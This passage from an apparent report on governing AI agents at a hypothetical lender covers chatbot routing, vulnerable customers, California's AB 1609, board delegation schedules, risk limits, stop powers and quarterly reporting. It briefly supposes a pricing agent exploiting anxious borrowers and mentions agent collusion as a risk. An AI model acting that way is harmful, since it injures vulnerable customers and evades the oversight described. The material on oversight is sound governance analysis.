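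The savings are misleading too. If a chatbot conversation costs 50p and a specialist's call costs £12, the formula gives an average cost of £2.75 for each of the 160 customers sent to the chatbot. That saves £9.25 per customer, or £1,480 a day, but £6 of the £9.25 is saved only because half of them gave up. If one of those 80 people defaults on £4,000 that a repayment plan would have recovered, the lender loses more than it saved that day.

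### Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of its customer service chats in its first month. The company said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time staff, resolved requests in under two minutes instead of 11, and satisfied customers as well as human agents did. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again, on flexible remote contracts, so that customers could always reach a person.

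Klarna did not give up on AI, although people often say it did. In November 2025 the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 people, more than before. Klarna's satisfaction figures and Siemiatkowski's later remarks can both be right, since average satisfaction across millions of simple questions could stay high while customers with difficult problems got worse service.

Commonwealth Bank, Australia's largest bank, said in July 2025 that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union disputed this, saying that calls were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. In August the bank reversed the cuts and apologised, saying it had not adequately considered everything relevant when it decided it didn't need the roles. The bot may have taken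 2,000 calls a week, but that figure doesn't show how many calls remained or how long they took.

Independent measurements are scarce, and the best one concerns AI that helps staff. In a study of 5,172 customer support workers published in 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found that those who received suggested replies from an AI system resolved 15% more issues an hour on average. Later that year, Qualtrics, a survey company, asked more than 20,000 consumers about AI. Nearly one in five of those who had used it for customer service said they had got no benefit from it, almost four times the rate for AI in general. The CFPB's report also cited a survey in which 78% of chatbot users eventually needed a person, but it dates from 2022 and is weak evidence about current models.

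This evidence suggests that a company can automate much of its customer service but should be slow to dismiss the people who handle the rest.

### What the FCA found about vulnerable customers

The FCA's *Guidance for firms on the fair treatment of vulnerable customers* defines vulnerable customers as people whose circumstances make them especially susceptible to harm, particularly when a firm doesn't take appropriate care. Characteristics that can make someone vulnerable include poor health, events such as taking on caring duties, little ability to absorb a financial shock, and difficulty with reading or numbers. About half of British adults have at least one of these characteristics, according to Legal 500's *Consumer Duty And Vulnerable Customers* (2026). If the lender sent all such customers to a person, it would need 56 staff on duty to handle 2,500 customers a day at ten minutes each.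 The agent therefore has to recognise which customers need extra help with the problem at hand.

The FCA's October 2026 examples of good practice include a firm that kept a live list of vulnerability signals. The Paypers reports that the firm's chatbot used the list to flag people who might need extra support from human advisers. At the lender, such a list might include a mention of redundancy or a death, or several failed attempts to answer the same question. Staff can easily read and correct a list like this. If they discover that customers in trouble often ask to "skip a month", they can add the phrase the same day.

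The FCA also criticised firms that excluded vulnerable consumers by default or launched automated services without enough testing. Lewis Silkin adds that the regulator was concerned about inflexible automated journeys and about heavy reliance on language models to spot vulnerability without proper tests and safeguards. Some firms had assumed that customers would understand what their AI wrote. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* contrasts them with a firm that tested its AI-assisted complaint replies on a sample of consumers before using them.

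Neither a list nor a model can detect what customers hide. Research described in Grant Thornton's *Vulnerable customers* found that many people felt uncomfortable discussing their circumstances with a financial firm because they were embarrassed or feared a worse deal. A chatbot might help some of them. Computer Weekly reports the view that customers, especially younger ones, disclose money worries more easily to a chatbot than to a person, though the article also quotes a company that sells customer service software.

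Recognising a customer's difficulty helps only if something then changes for them. Tuahene (2026), in *FCA urges firms to be clearer about support for vulnerable customers*, reports that when the FCA asked firms how they adapted products for vulnerable customers, many described how they identified them. Some payments firms could not show that what they knew about a customer led to suitable support. Insurance Age's *FCA finds ineffective monitoring of outcomes for vulnerable customers* reports that most firms in one FCA review couldn't show that they monitored these customers' outcomes effectively and acted on them. Many of these failings have nothing to do with AI, so a firm that automates its existing process may reproduce them.

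### A right to reach a person

California's AB 1609, the most detailed American law on this, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to businesses with more than $500 million in annual US revenue. They must tell customers that a chatbot is artificial if it would probably mislead a reasonable person. They must also offer a simple way to ask for a person on every customer service channel, including chatbots and telephone lines.

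After a customer asks for a person, the business must make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes, or give them an appointment within one business day. According to Fox Rothschild's *California AB 1609 Requires Large Businesses To Disclose AI Customer Service Bots* (2026), it must then try to keep each further wait to 15 minutes and the total wait to an hour. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. Customers can't sue under the law itself, but they may be able to use a violation to bring a claim under the state's unfair competition law, according to National Law Review's *California’s New Chatbot Law Requires Human Customer-Service Access*.

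The law has some large gaps. The duty to offer a person applies only in regular business hours. Infobae's *California permitirá pedir atención humana a las grandes empresas* (2026) gives a benchmark of ten hours a day for five days a week, or eight hours a day for seven. An appointment on the next business day satisfies the law, so the customer who had to pay a bill that day could still get a late fee. The law also exempts consumer reporting agencies, which compile credit files. Americans can't choose which agencies hold their data, so these agencies have less commercial reason than most companies to answer the phone.

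New York City proposed its own rule on 20 October 2026, according to PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026). It would require companies to provide a single button for reaching a person and to keep records for three years. Since June 2026, people in the EU who buy many kinds of financial services online have had a right to ask for a person before they sign and, in justified cases, afterwards. Britain has no general right of this kind. Its right to human intervention in automated decisions may not apply when a company sends someone to a chatbot, so the lender's customers depend mainly on the FCA's broader rules about good outcomes and support.

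### Controls for a routing agent

The lender can use a fixed rule outside the model to guarantee that customers can reach a person. The rule transfers anyone who asks for a person, mentions being unable to pay or fails twice to get an answer, whatever the agent predicts. This should also work for people who can't log in. In one CFPB case, someone disputed owing a debt at all, but the collection company's phone system asked for details of an account that didn't exist, and its chatbot told them to sign in to that account.

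The lender needs enough staff to honor this guarantee. If 4,000 customers a day start with the chatbot and 10% ask for a person, staff will have 400 calls to take. At ten minutes a call, that would occupy nine people. Suppliers' charges also matter. PYMNTS reports that Zendesk, which sells customer service software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. This makes it cheaper for the lender to pass a customer to a person, but it also gives the supplier a reason to prefer that its chatbot finish the conversation.

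The lender should bar the agent from using predicted profit, or a customer's likelihood of giving up, to decide who gets help. Information about vulnerability calls for a different restriction, because the agent needs it to direct people to suitable support. A joint statement by the FCA and ICO, Britain's financial conduct and data protection regulators, describes a firm that calculated a vulnerability score from transactions and chats and used it to adjust customers' support. A sales or pricing agent could use the same score to identify customers who are unlikely to shop around. The lender should therefore let support staff and the routing agent use the score, but keep it out of sales and personalised pricing.

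Customers also shouldn't have to explain a bereavement or illness to every new agent. Financial Institutions News reports that the FCA praised both "tell-us-once" systems, which apply the same adjustments to later contacts, and firms that reported vulnerable customers' outcomes separately.

Those reports have to include customers who gave up. The lender could phone a random sample of them each day to ask whether they still need help. It could count a problem as solved only if the customer doesn't raise it again through any channel within, say, a week. To identify who was in difficulty, it should use later missed payments and staff notes as well as the agent's labels, which leave out everyone the agent failed to recognise.

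The lender could also send a random 1% of customers straight to a person, whatever the agent recommends. That is 50 customers a day, or 1,500 in 30 days, of whom about 60 would be in financial difficulty. If 90% of those 60 got help, compared with 60% of the customers in difficulty whom the agent had routed, the lender would have strong evidence within a month that the agent was sending people to the wrong place, even if nobody had complained.

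## What the board sets, sees and can stop

The head of credit can fix a fault in the credit agent, but shouldn't decide alone how much harm from such faults the lender will accept. That decision belongs to the board, which meets only a few times a year. If the hypothetical lender's board meets every 90 days, the lender's agents make 1.8 million decisions between meetings.

### The board's work and management's

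KPMG describes the board's job as governing the authority a company gives its agents. The law firm A&O Shearman's guide, *The Board's Role In Governing AI, Agents And Beyond* (2026), says the board should oversee strategy, risk appetite and resources, and management should turn these into practical limits. At the lender, the board would decide whether an agent may refuse a loan without a person's approval. The head of credit would choose the agent, write its instructions and run it.

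If a board picks the supplier or edits the prompts, it can no longer judge that work independently, and it would probably do the work badly. But approving a general AI policy and leaving the rest to management doesn't set any limits.

### Which decisions agents may take

Many boards keep a list of decisions that only they can make, such as large acquisitions. A delegation schedule does something similar for agents. The lender's might begin like this:

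| Agent | May do alone | Needs a person's approval | May never do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Credit | Offer up to £10,000, or refuse a loan | Offer £10,000 to £15,000 | Offer more than £15,000, or write off a debt |
| Pricing | Quote between the cost-based floor and ceiling | Quote below the floor | Contact a competitor |
| Routing | Choose a team or the chatbot | Move a customer out of the financial-difficulty team | Refuse a customer who asks for a person |

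Separate software can enforce these limits, but the board has to set them. *Governing AI agents from the boardroom* (Evans, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), a guide for Australian directors, calls the limits in the last column "bright lines". Its examples include decisions with significant legal consequences and actions that affect vulnerable people. Corporate Board Member's *Beyond The Sandbox* would bar unsupervised AI decisions in highly regulated areas.

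Taken literally, these rules would stop the credit agent from deciding anything alone and require the routing agent to get approval before sending a bereaved customer to the right team. A cautious board could still adopt the rules, but even a six-minute review of every credit file would take 40 reviewers.

An approval also has to end when the agent changes. Evans and colleagues suggest classifying agents by function, predictability, operating environment, access and autonomy, and reassessing an agent when any of these changes materially. Before the routing agent could offer repayment plans, for example, the board would need to add that power to the schedule.

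### Risk appetite in numbers

"A low appetite for customer harm" sounds prudent, but nobody can tell whether the lender is keeping to it. The board could instead accept at most £50,000 of compensation from any one fault. For the fault that misreads self-employed income, which causes 450 wrong decisions a day at £200 each, management can turn that limit into a deadline:

time allowed = £50,000 ÷ (450 × £200 a day) = 0.56 days, or about 13 hours

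The lender can stop the fault in about six hours on a weekday, well within the deadline, but would miss the deadline if nobody read an alert over a weekend. The board therefore has to pay for weekend cover, let software stop the agent automatically, or openly accept a higher limit.

For illegal decisions, the board should set the number that triggers a stop or a report, rather than an acceptable rate. Directors may not choose to break the law, and a limit of "no more than 1% unlawful refusals" would look like permission for 30 a day. When software can check a rule exactly, such as a legal maximum interest rate, a single violation should trigger the stop or report.

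### The agent register

Corporate Board Member advises directors to ask for an agent register that includes each agent's risk tier. The credit agent's entry might list the head of credit, the records the agent can read, the loans it can offer, its model version and the date of its last full test.

The magazine's lowest tier covers agents that only read information. Its middle tier covers actions the company can reverse, and its highest covers irreversible ones, such as making payments and deleting data. A loan refusal can be hard to undo even though it moves no money, so the lender should put refusals in the highest tier.

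PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* (2026) recommends that a company's inventory also cover AI inside suppliers' software and tools that employees use. These are hard to find. In a survey of 2,000 senior technology executives by IBM (2026) and Oxford Economics between January and April, 70% said teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track it.

A company can check the register by giving every agent its own login credentials, as Corporate Board Member recommends, and comparing the credentials in use with the register. If the register lists 40 agents but 46 sets of agent credentials were active last month, six agents are missing from it. Directors need to know how many agents have no owner or an overdue test, and whether anyone owns more agents than they can look after, but they don't need to read every entry.

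### When a fault reaches the board

The organisations in IBM's survey had an average of 54 agent incidents in a year, meaning unintended or harmful events that a person had to correct. About 17% of these, or roughly nine per organisation on average, took more than four hours to contain. Directors don't need an urgent call about every incident, but they shouldn't wait three months to hear about one that serious.

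The lender could base its thresholds on the number of customers affected, since it will know that before it knows the cost. If a fault may have affected 100 customers, the agent's owner tells the chief executive and the chief risk officer the same day. If it may have affected 250 customers (£50,000 at £200 each), or if an emergency stop fails, they tell the chair of the board's risk committee within 24 hours. The alert system should copy in the chief risk officer automatically, because an owner may hope to fix a fault before anyone else notices.

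### Independent tests and the power to stop

Internal audit checks whether other departments' controls work. It normally reports directly to the board's audit committee, so it does not depend on the executives it examines. PwC suggests that internal audit or an outside firm validate the highest-risk systems, and KPMG says independent assurance may be appropriate when agents materially affect prices or credit decisions. Both firms sell this kind of work, but there is still reason for an independent check, because the head of credit has an interest in reporting that the credit agent works well. Internal audit could choose a random sample of files to review, trigger alerts to see who responds, and use the original logs to recalculate the figures the board receives.

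The board also has to give someone the power to stop an agent between meetings. A single director normally doesn't have this power unless the board grants it in advance. The lender's board could let the owner or the chief risk officer stop an agent at any time, and let the chair of the risk committee order a stop if they refuse.

Giving that power to a non-executive is risky because the chair knows less about the agent than its owner does, and stopping the credit agent would leave nine out of ten applicants waiting. The board could therefore limit the chair's order to 72 hours and require the committee to meet within that time. Management would need the committee's consent to restart the agent before the order expires.

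Evans and colleagues recommend that people without specialist technical knowledge be able to stop an agent, and that companies test this as they would any business continuity plan. The people with the power to stop the agent should take part in the test, preferably at a weekend.

### One page every quarter

The lender's quarterly report could fit on a page:

| | Pricing agent | Credit agent | Routing agent |
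| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Owner | Head of pricing | Head of credit | Customer service product manager |
| Decisions | 1,080,000 | 270,000 | 450,000 |
| Limits reached | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| Actions blocked | 3,200 | 610 | 0 |
| Overrides, out of decisions reviewed | 90 of 1,800 | 97 of 3,240 | 108 of 900 |
| Errors found in 300 random files | 2 | 6 | 15 |
| Slowest time to stop (board's limit) | 1 hour (4 hours) | 9 hours (13 hours) | 3 hours (24 hours) |

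"Limits reached" counts the times an agent hit a cap on its total activity, such as £500,000 of lending in an hour. "Actions blocked" counts individual proposals that the software stopped. An override is a decision that a person reviewed and changed. Internal audit picks the 300 files for each agent and simulates faults to measure the time to stop.

The routing agent has the highest error rate, at 5%, but most of its errors delay a customer by a few minutes. The check has blocked none of the agent's actions, so the board should ask internal audit whether the check still works.

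### From six errors to a decision

The credit agent's six errors amount to a 2% error rate. At that rate, 270,000 decisions would include 5,400 errors, which would cost £1.08 million to put right at £200 each. Yet six errors look reassuring on their own, and management could truthfully call the result 98% accuracy.

With a sample of only 300, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 4.3%, or about 2,000 to 11,600 wrong decisions. Even 2,000 would cost £400,000, eight times the board's limit for a single fault. So if the six errors have the same cause, the directors don't need a larger sample before they act.

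Suppose the six files share a cause. All are refusals of self-employed applicants in which the agent counted a vehicle lease twice, as a living cost and as a debt. The daily income test didn't catch the mistake because the agent recorded their incomes correctly. If 45 of the 300 files came from self-employed people, the error rate was 13% for them and zero for everyone else, compared with 2% overall. The odds that six unrelated errors would all fall in that group are roughly one in 100,000.

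The board should now change one line of its delegation schedule so that the agent may still approve loans to self-employed applicants, but a person must approve any refusal. If the agent refuses half of the 450 who apply each day, underwriters will have 225 refusals to review. With the 36 larger loans they already check, that makes 261 files a day, which the ten underwriters can handle.

The board can also say what would restore the agent's authority. For example, internal audit might have to check 299 randomly chosen self-employed files without finding this error, which would make an error rate of 1% or more unlikely. Management's job is to fix the agent and search the quarter's roughly 20,000 self-employed refusals for leases the agent counted twice.

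Averages can also hide a slow response. If five tests each stopped an agent in an hour and a sixth, at a weekend, took 62 hours, the average would be about 11 hours, within the board's 13-hour limit. The report therefore gives the slowest time.

### Who chooses the figures

Boards have historically depended on management to define the information they receive, as Jørgensen (2026) points out in *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance*. Managers may prefer figures that make them look good, especially if their bonuses depend on the agent. Even scrupulous managers tend to report what is easy to count.

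PwC's sample list of 13 measures for boards includes the share of AI uses that a company has sorted into risk tiers and the share of significant incident issues it fixed on time. The lender could score 100% on both and still have 5,400 wrong decisions that nobody had recorded as incidents. Directors seem to notice the problem, since only 18% of those in PwC's 2026 survey gave a rating of good or excellent to the measures they received linking AI outcomes, risks and business performance.

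The lender's board should therefore itself choose the rows of the report and have internal audit check the numbers. If management wants to change a definition, it should show the old and new figures side by side for at least a year. The report should also give managers space to raise anything the fixed rows miss, since they often know about a problem before anyone can measure it.

Jørgensen, who works for a company that sells services to boards, expects AI to help directors analyse information for themselves, and thinks people may then expect more of directors. An AI tool could have found that all six errors involved self-employed people. But it could not have found customers who gave up and left no record, so directors would still depend on someone deciding to look for those customers.

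### Which committee should watch agents

PwC says the full board typically oversees AI strategy, while committees take different parts of the risk.

| | Work it suits | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full board | Delegation schedule and risk appetite | Has little time for detail |
| Audit committee | Internal audit's tests; agents used in financial reporting | Often has too much work already |
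| Risk committee | Quarterly report and serious incidents | Many companies outside finance don't have one |
| Technology committee | Security, suppliers and major investments | May overlook a business error in software that works |

Corporate Board Member suggests that boards consider a technology committee because audit committees are so busy. PwC cites figures showing that only 17% of S&P 500 boards have one, up from 15% in 2021.

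At the lender, the risk committee should take the lead. The double-counted lease was a lending mistake, and a technology committee looking at security and outages could have missed it. A software company might reasonably choose a different committee. The committee that sets executives' pay also has a role, because it can make sure the head of credit doesn't lose a bonus by stopping the agent. One committee should still read the whole page, or each may assume another is dealing with the errors.

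### Experts and overloaded boards

In PwC's survey, 71% of directors said AI was the capability their board most needed to strengthen. A director who has run automated systems might ask questions others might not think of, such as whether the supplier changed the model after the last test. But the other directors may leave the whole subject to that person, and knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly.

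PwC treats a specialist director as one option and says directors need to understand AI well enough to oversee it but don't need to be experts. The six errors support that view, since a director needed only to multiply 2% by 270,000 and ask who the six applicants were. For most companies, training the whole board and paying an outside adviser when necessary is probably better than reserving a seat for an expert. A company whose main business runs on agents has a stronger case for reserving one.

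Advice to boards adds to the overload. PwC's guide lists 19 sets of questions for management and KPMG's lists 13. At five minutes per set, a board that asked them all would spend two hours and 40 minutes on AI. A short report with fixed limits takes less time and is more likely to show directors when they need to make a decision.

### What boards do now

IBM published a second survey in October 2026. According to Market Business News' *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag, IBM survey finds*, the research company Censuswide questioned 3,221 executives in September at organisations with at least 1,000 staff in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

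Of these, 98% had formally assigned responsibility for AI risk at board level, and 26% had a board committee dedicated to AI (Gibson, 2026, *AI agents are testing corporate governance*). Other answers suggest that the assignment is often vague. Only 37% had a formal, board-reviewed figure for the financial risk from gaps in their AI governance. When IBM asked who was responsible for harm caused by agents, the most common answer was the chief information or technology officer, given by only 17%.

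About 80% of respondents said an AI incident had reached their board or senior executives in the past year, and 40% of those had changed a policy in response. So about 48% of all respondents had an incident reach that level but did not mention a policy change. Market Business News cautions that these companies may have responded in other ways, such as repairing the software or retraining staff. The survey combines boards with senior executives, so it doesn't show how many boards heard about an incident. IBM sells AI and consulting, so it benefits if companies worry about their governance.

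*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) searched 539 public documents from 200 companies for any acknowledgement of 24 kinds of AI risk. The sample included the world's 100 largest listed companies and 100 chosen at random from the next 900. Among the 100 largest, 32% acknowledged none of the risks, and the researchers estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none.

Of the 100 largest companies, 41% acknowledged the risk of discrimination, but only 4% acknowledged the risk of losing human agency, which includes handing key decisions to AI. Only one mentioned the risks of agents interacting with each other, such as collusion. None of the 39 financial companies in the study acknowledged either of the last two risks, although many banks and insurers are starting to use agents.

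A company may manage a risk without writing about it, so this is weak evidence about what happens in boardrooms. The researchers collected the documents in early 2026 and later invited companies to correct the record, but only 16 replied. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded the work and reviewed its design. Saeri and colleagues also found that 71 of the 100 largest companies described some action to reduce AI risks, but they rarely said which risk an action addressed. A shareholder therefore can't tell whether the actions match the company's main risks.

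### What investors ask for

Glass Lewis, which advises large investors on how to vote at shareholder meetings, introduced a policy on AI for 2025. According to Perkins Coie's *Glass Lewis Voting Policy Changes for 2025*, Glass Lewis expects companies to provide "clear disclosure concerning the role of the board in overseeing issues related to ..." and to explain how they keep directors informed about AI. It generally considers voting against directors over AI only after poor oversight has caused shareholders material harm, so a board with no delegation schedule faces little immediate pressure.

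The main changes to Glass Lewis's guidelines for 2026 concerned subjects other than AI, such as executive pay (Bell, Gartland and Grasso, *Glass Lewis Publishes 2026 Benchmark Policy Guidelines*, 2026). The firm will keep a single standard policy for the 2027 season, but from September 2027 it plans to offer investors four sets of recommendations based on different views of governance (Mondaq, *Glass Lewis Shifts To Multi-Perspective Research Model*, 2026). Most of its clients already use their own policies or a specialised one (Gunderson Dettmer, *Glass Lewis Invites Comment On Proposed 'Four Perspectives' Proxy Voting Research Model*, 2026). Boards will therefore have to ask their largest shareholders directly what they expect on AI.

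In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee recommended that companies disclose how their boards oversee AI. It found existing disclosures about AI risks "uneven and inconsistent", as Saeri and colleagues report. The committee can't make rules, and the SEC is moving towards asking less of companies. In September 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind the rule that lets shareholders put proposals in a company's voting papers, according to A&O Shearman's *Filling The Void* (2026). Without that rule, investors who want a report on AI agents could lose a cheap way to ask for one. The proxy advisers Glass Lewis and ISS also face a federal antitrust investigation, which A&O Shearman's *Proxy Advisory Firms Under Siege* (2026) describes as one of several threats to their influence.

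### Whether board oversight reduces harm

No study appears to have shown that board oversight of AI agents reduces the harm they do. A KPMG survey of more than 2,100 senior leaders in 20 countries comes closest to linking governance with results. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the survey found that 11% of organisations were getting measurable outcomes from AI at scale, and that more than 80% of these had governance in place, including board-level coverage. The firm calls governance an important differentiator.

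That conclusion depends on the same figure for the other 89%. If 80% of them also had governance in place, there would be no link. Even a real gap could have other causes. Large, well-run companies may be better at both AI and governance, and a company whose AI succeeds has more reason and more money to build controls around it. The same executives judged both their governance and their results. The survey also measured business success, so a pricing agent that raised profits by exploiting anxious borrowers might have counted as evidence for governance.

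IBM's June study measured harm and found 25% fewer incidents at organisations that built controls into their AI systems than at those relying on manual governance. But these are management's controls, and a board may have had nothing to do with them. The organisations with built-in controls also deployed 16 times as many agents, so the two groups probably differed in many other ways. A company with poor monitoring may also miss incidents.

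Experience outside AI is mixed. Saeri and colleagues cite research finding that listed companies in Britain cut their greenhouse gas emissions by about 8%, compared with similar European companies, after a rule required them to publish those emissions. This suggests that mandatory reporting can change behaviour, though emissions are easier to count than wrong refusals, and the companies were reporting to the public rather than to a board. At Boeing, the safety committee's record helped protect the directors in the door-plug case, but the board's attention to safety had not prevented the accident.

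Better evidence would come from comparing similar lenders before and after their boards adopted numerical limits, using complaints to the regulator and audits of refused applications. Executives' own accounts can't settle the question, because a board that looks harder for faults will probably report more of them at first.
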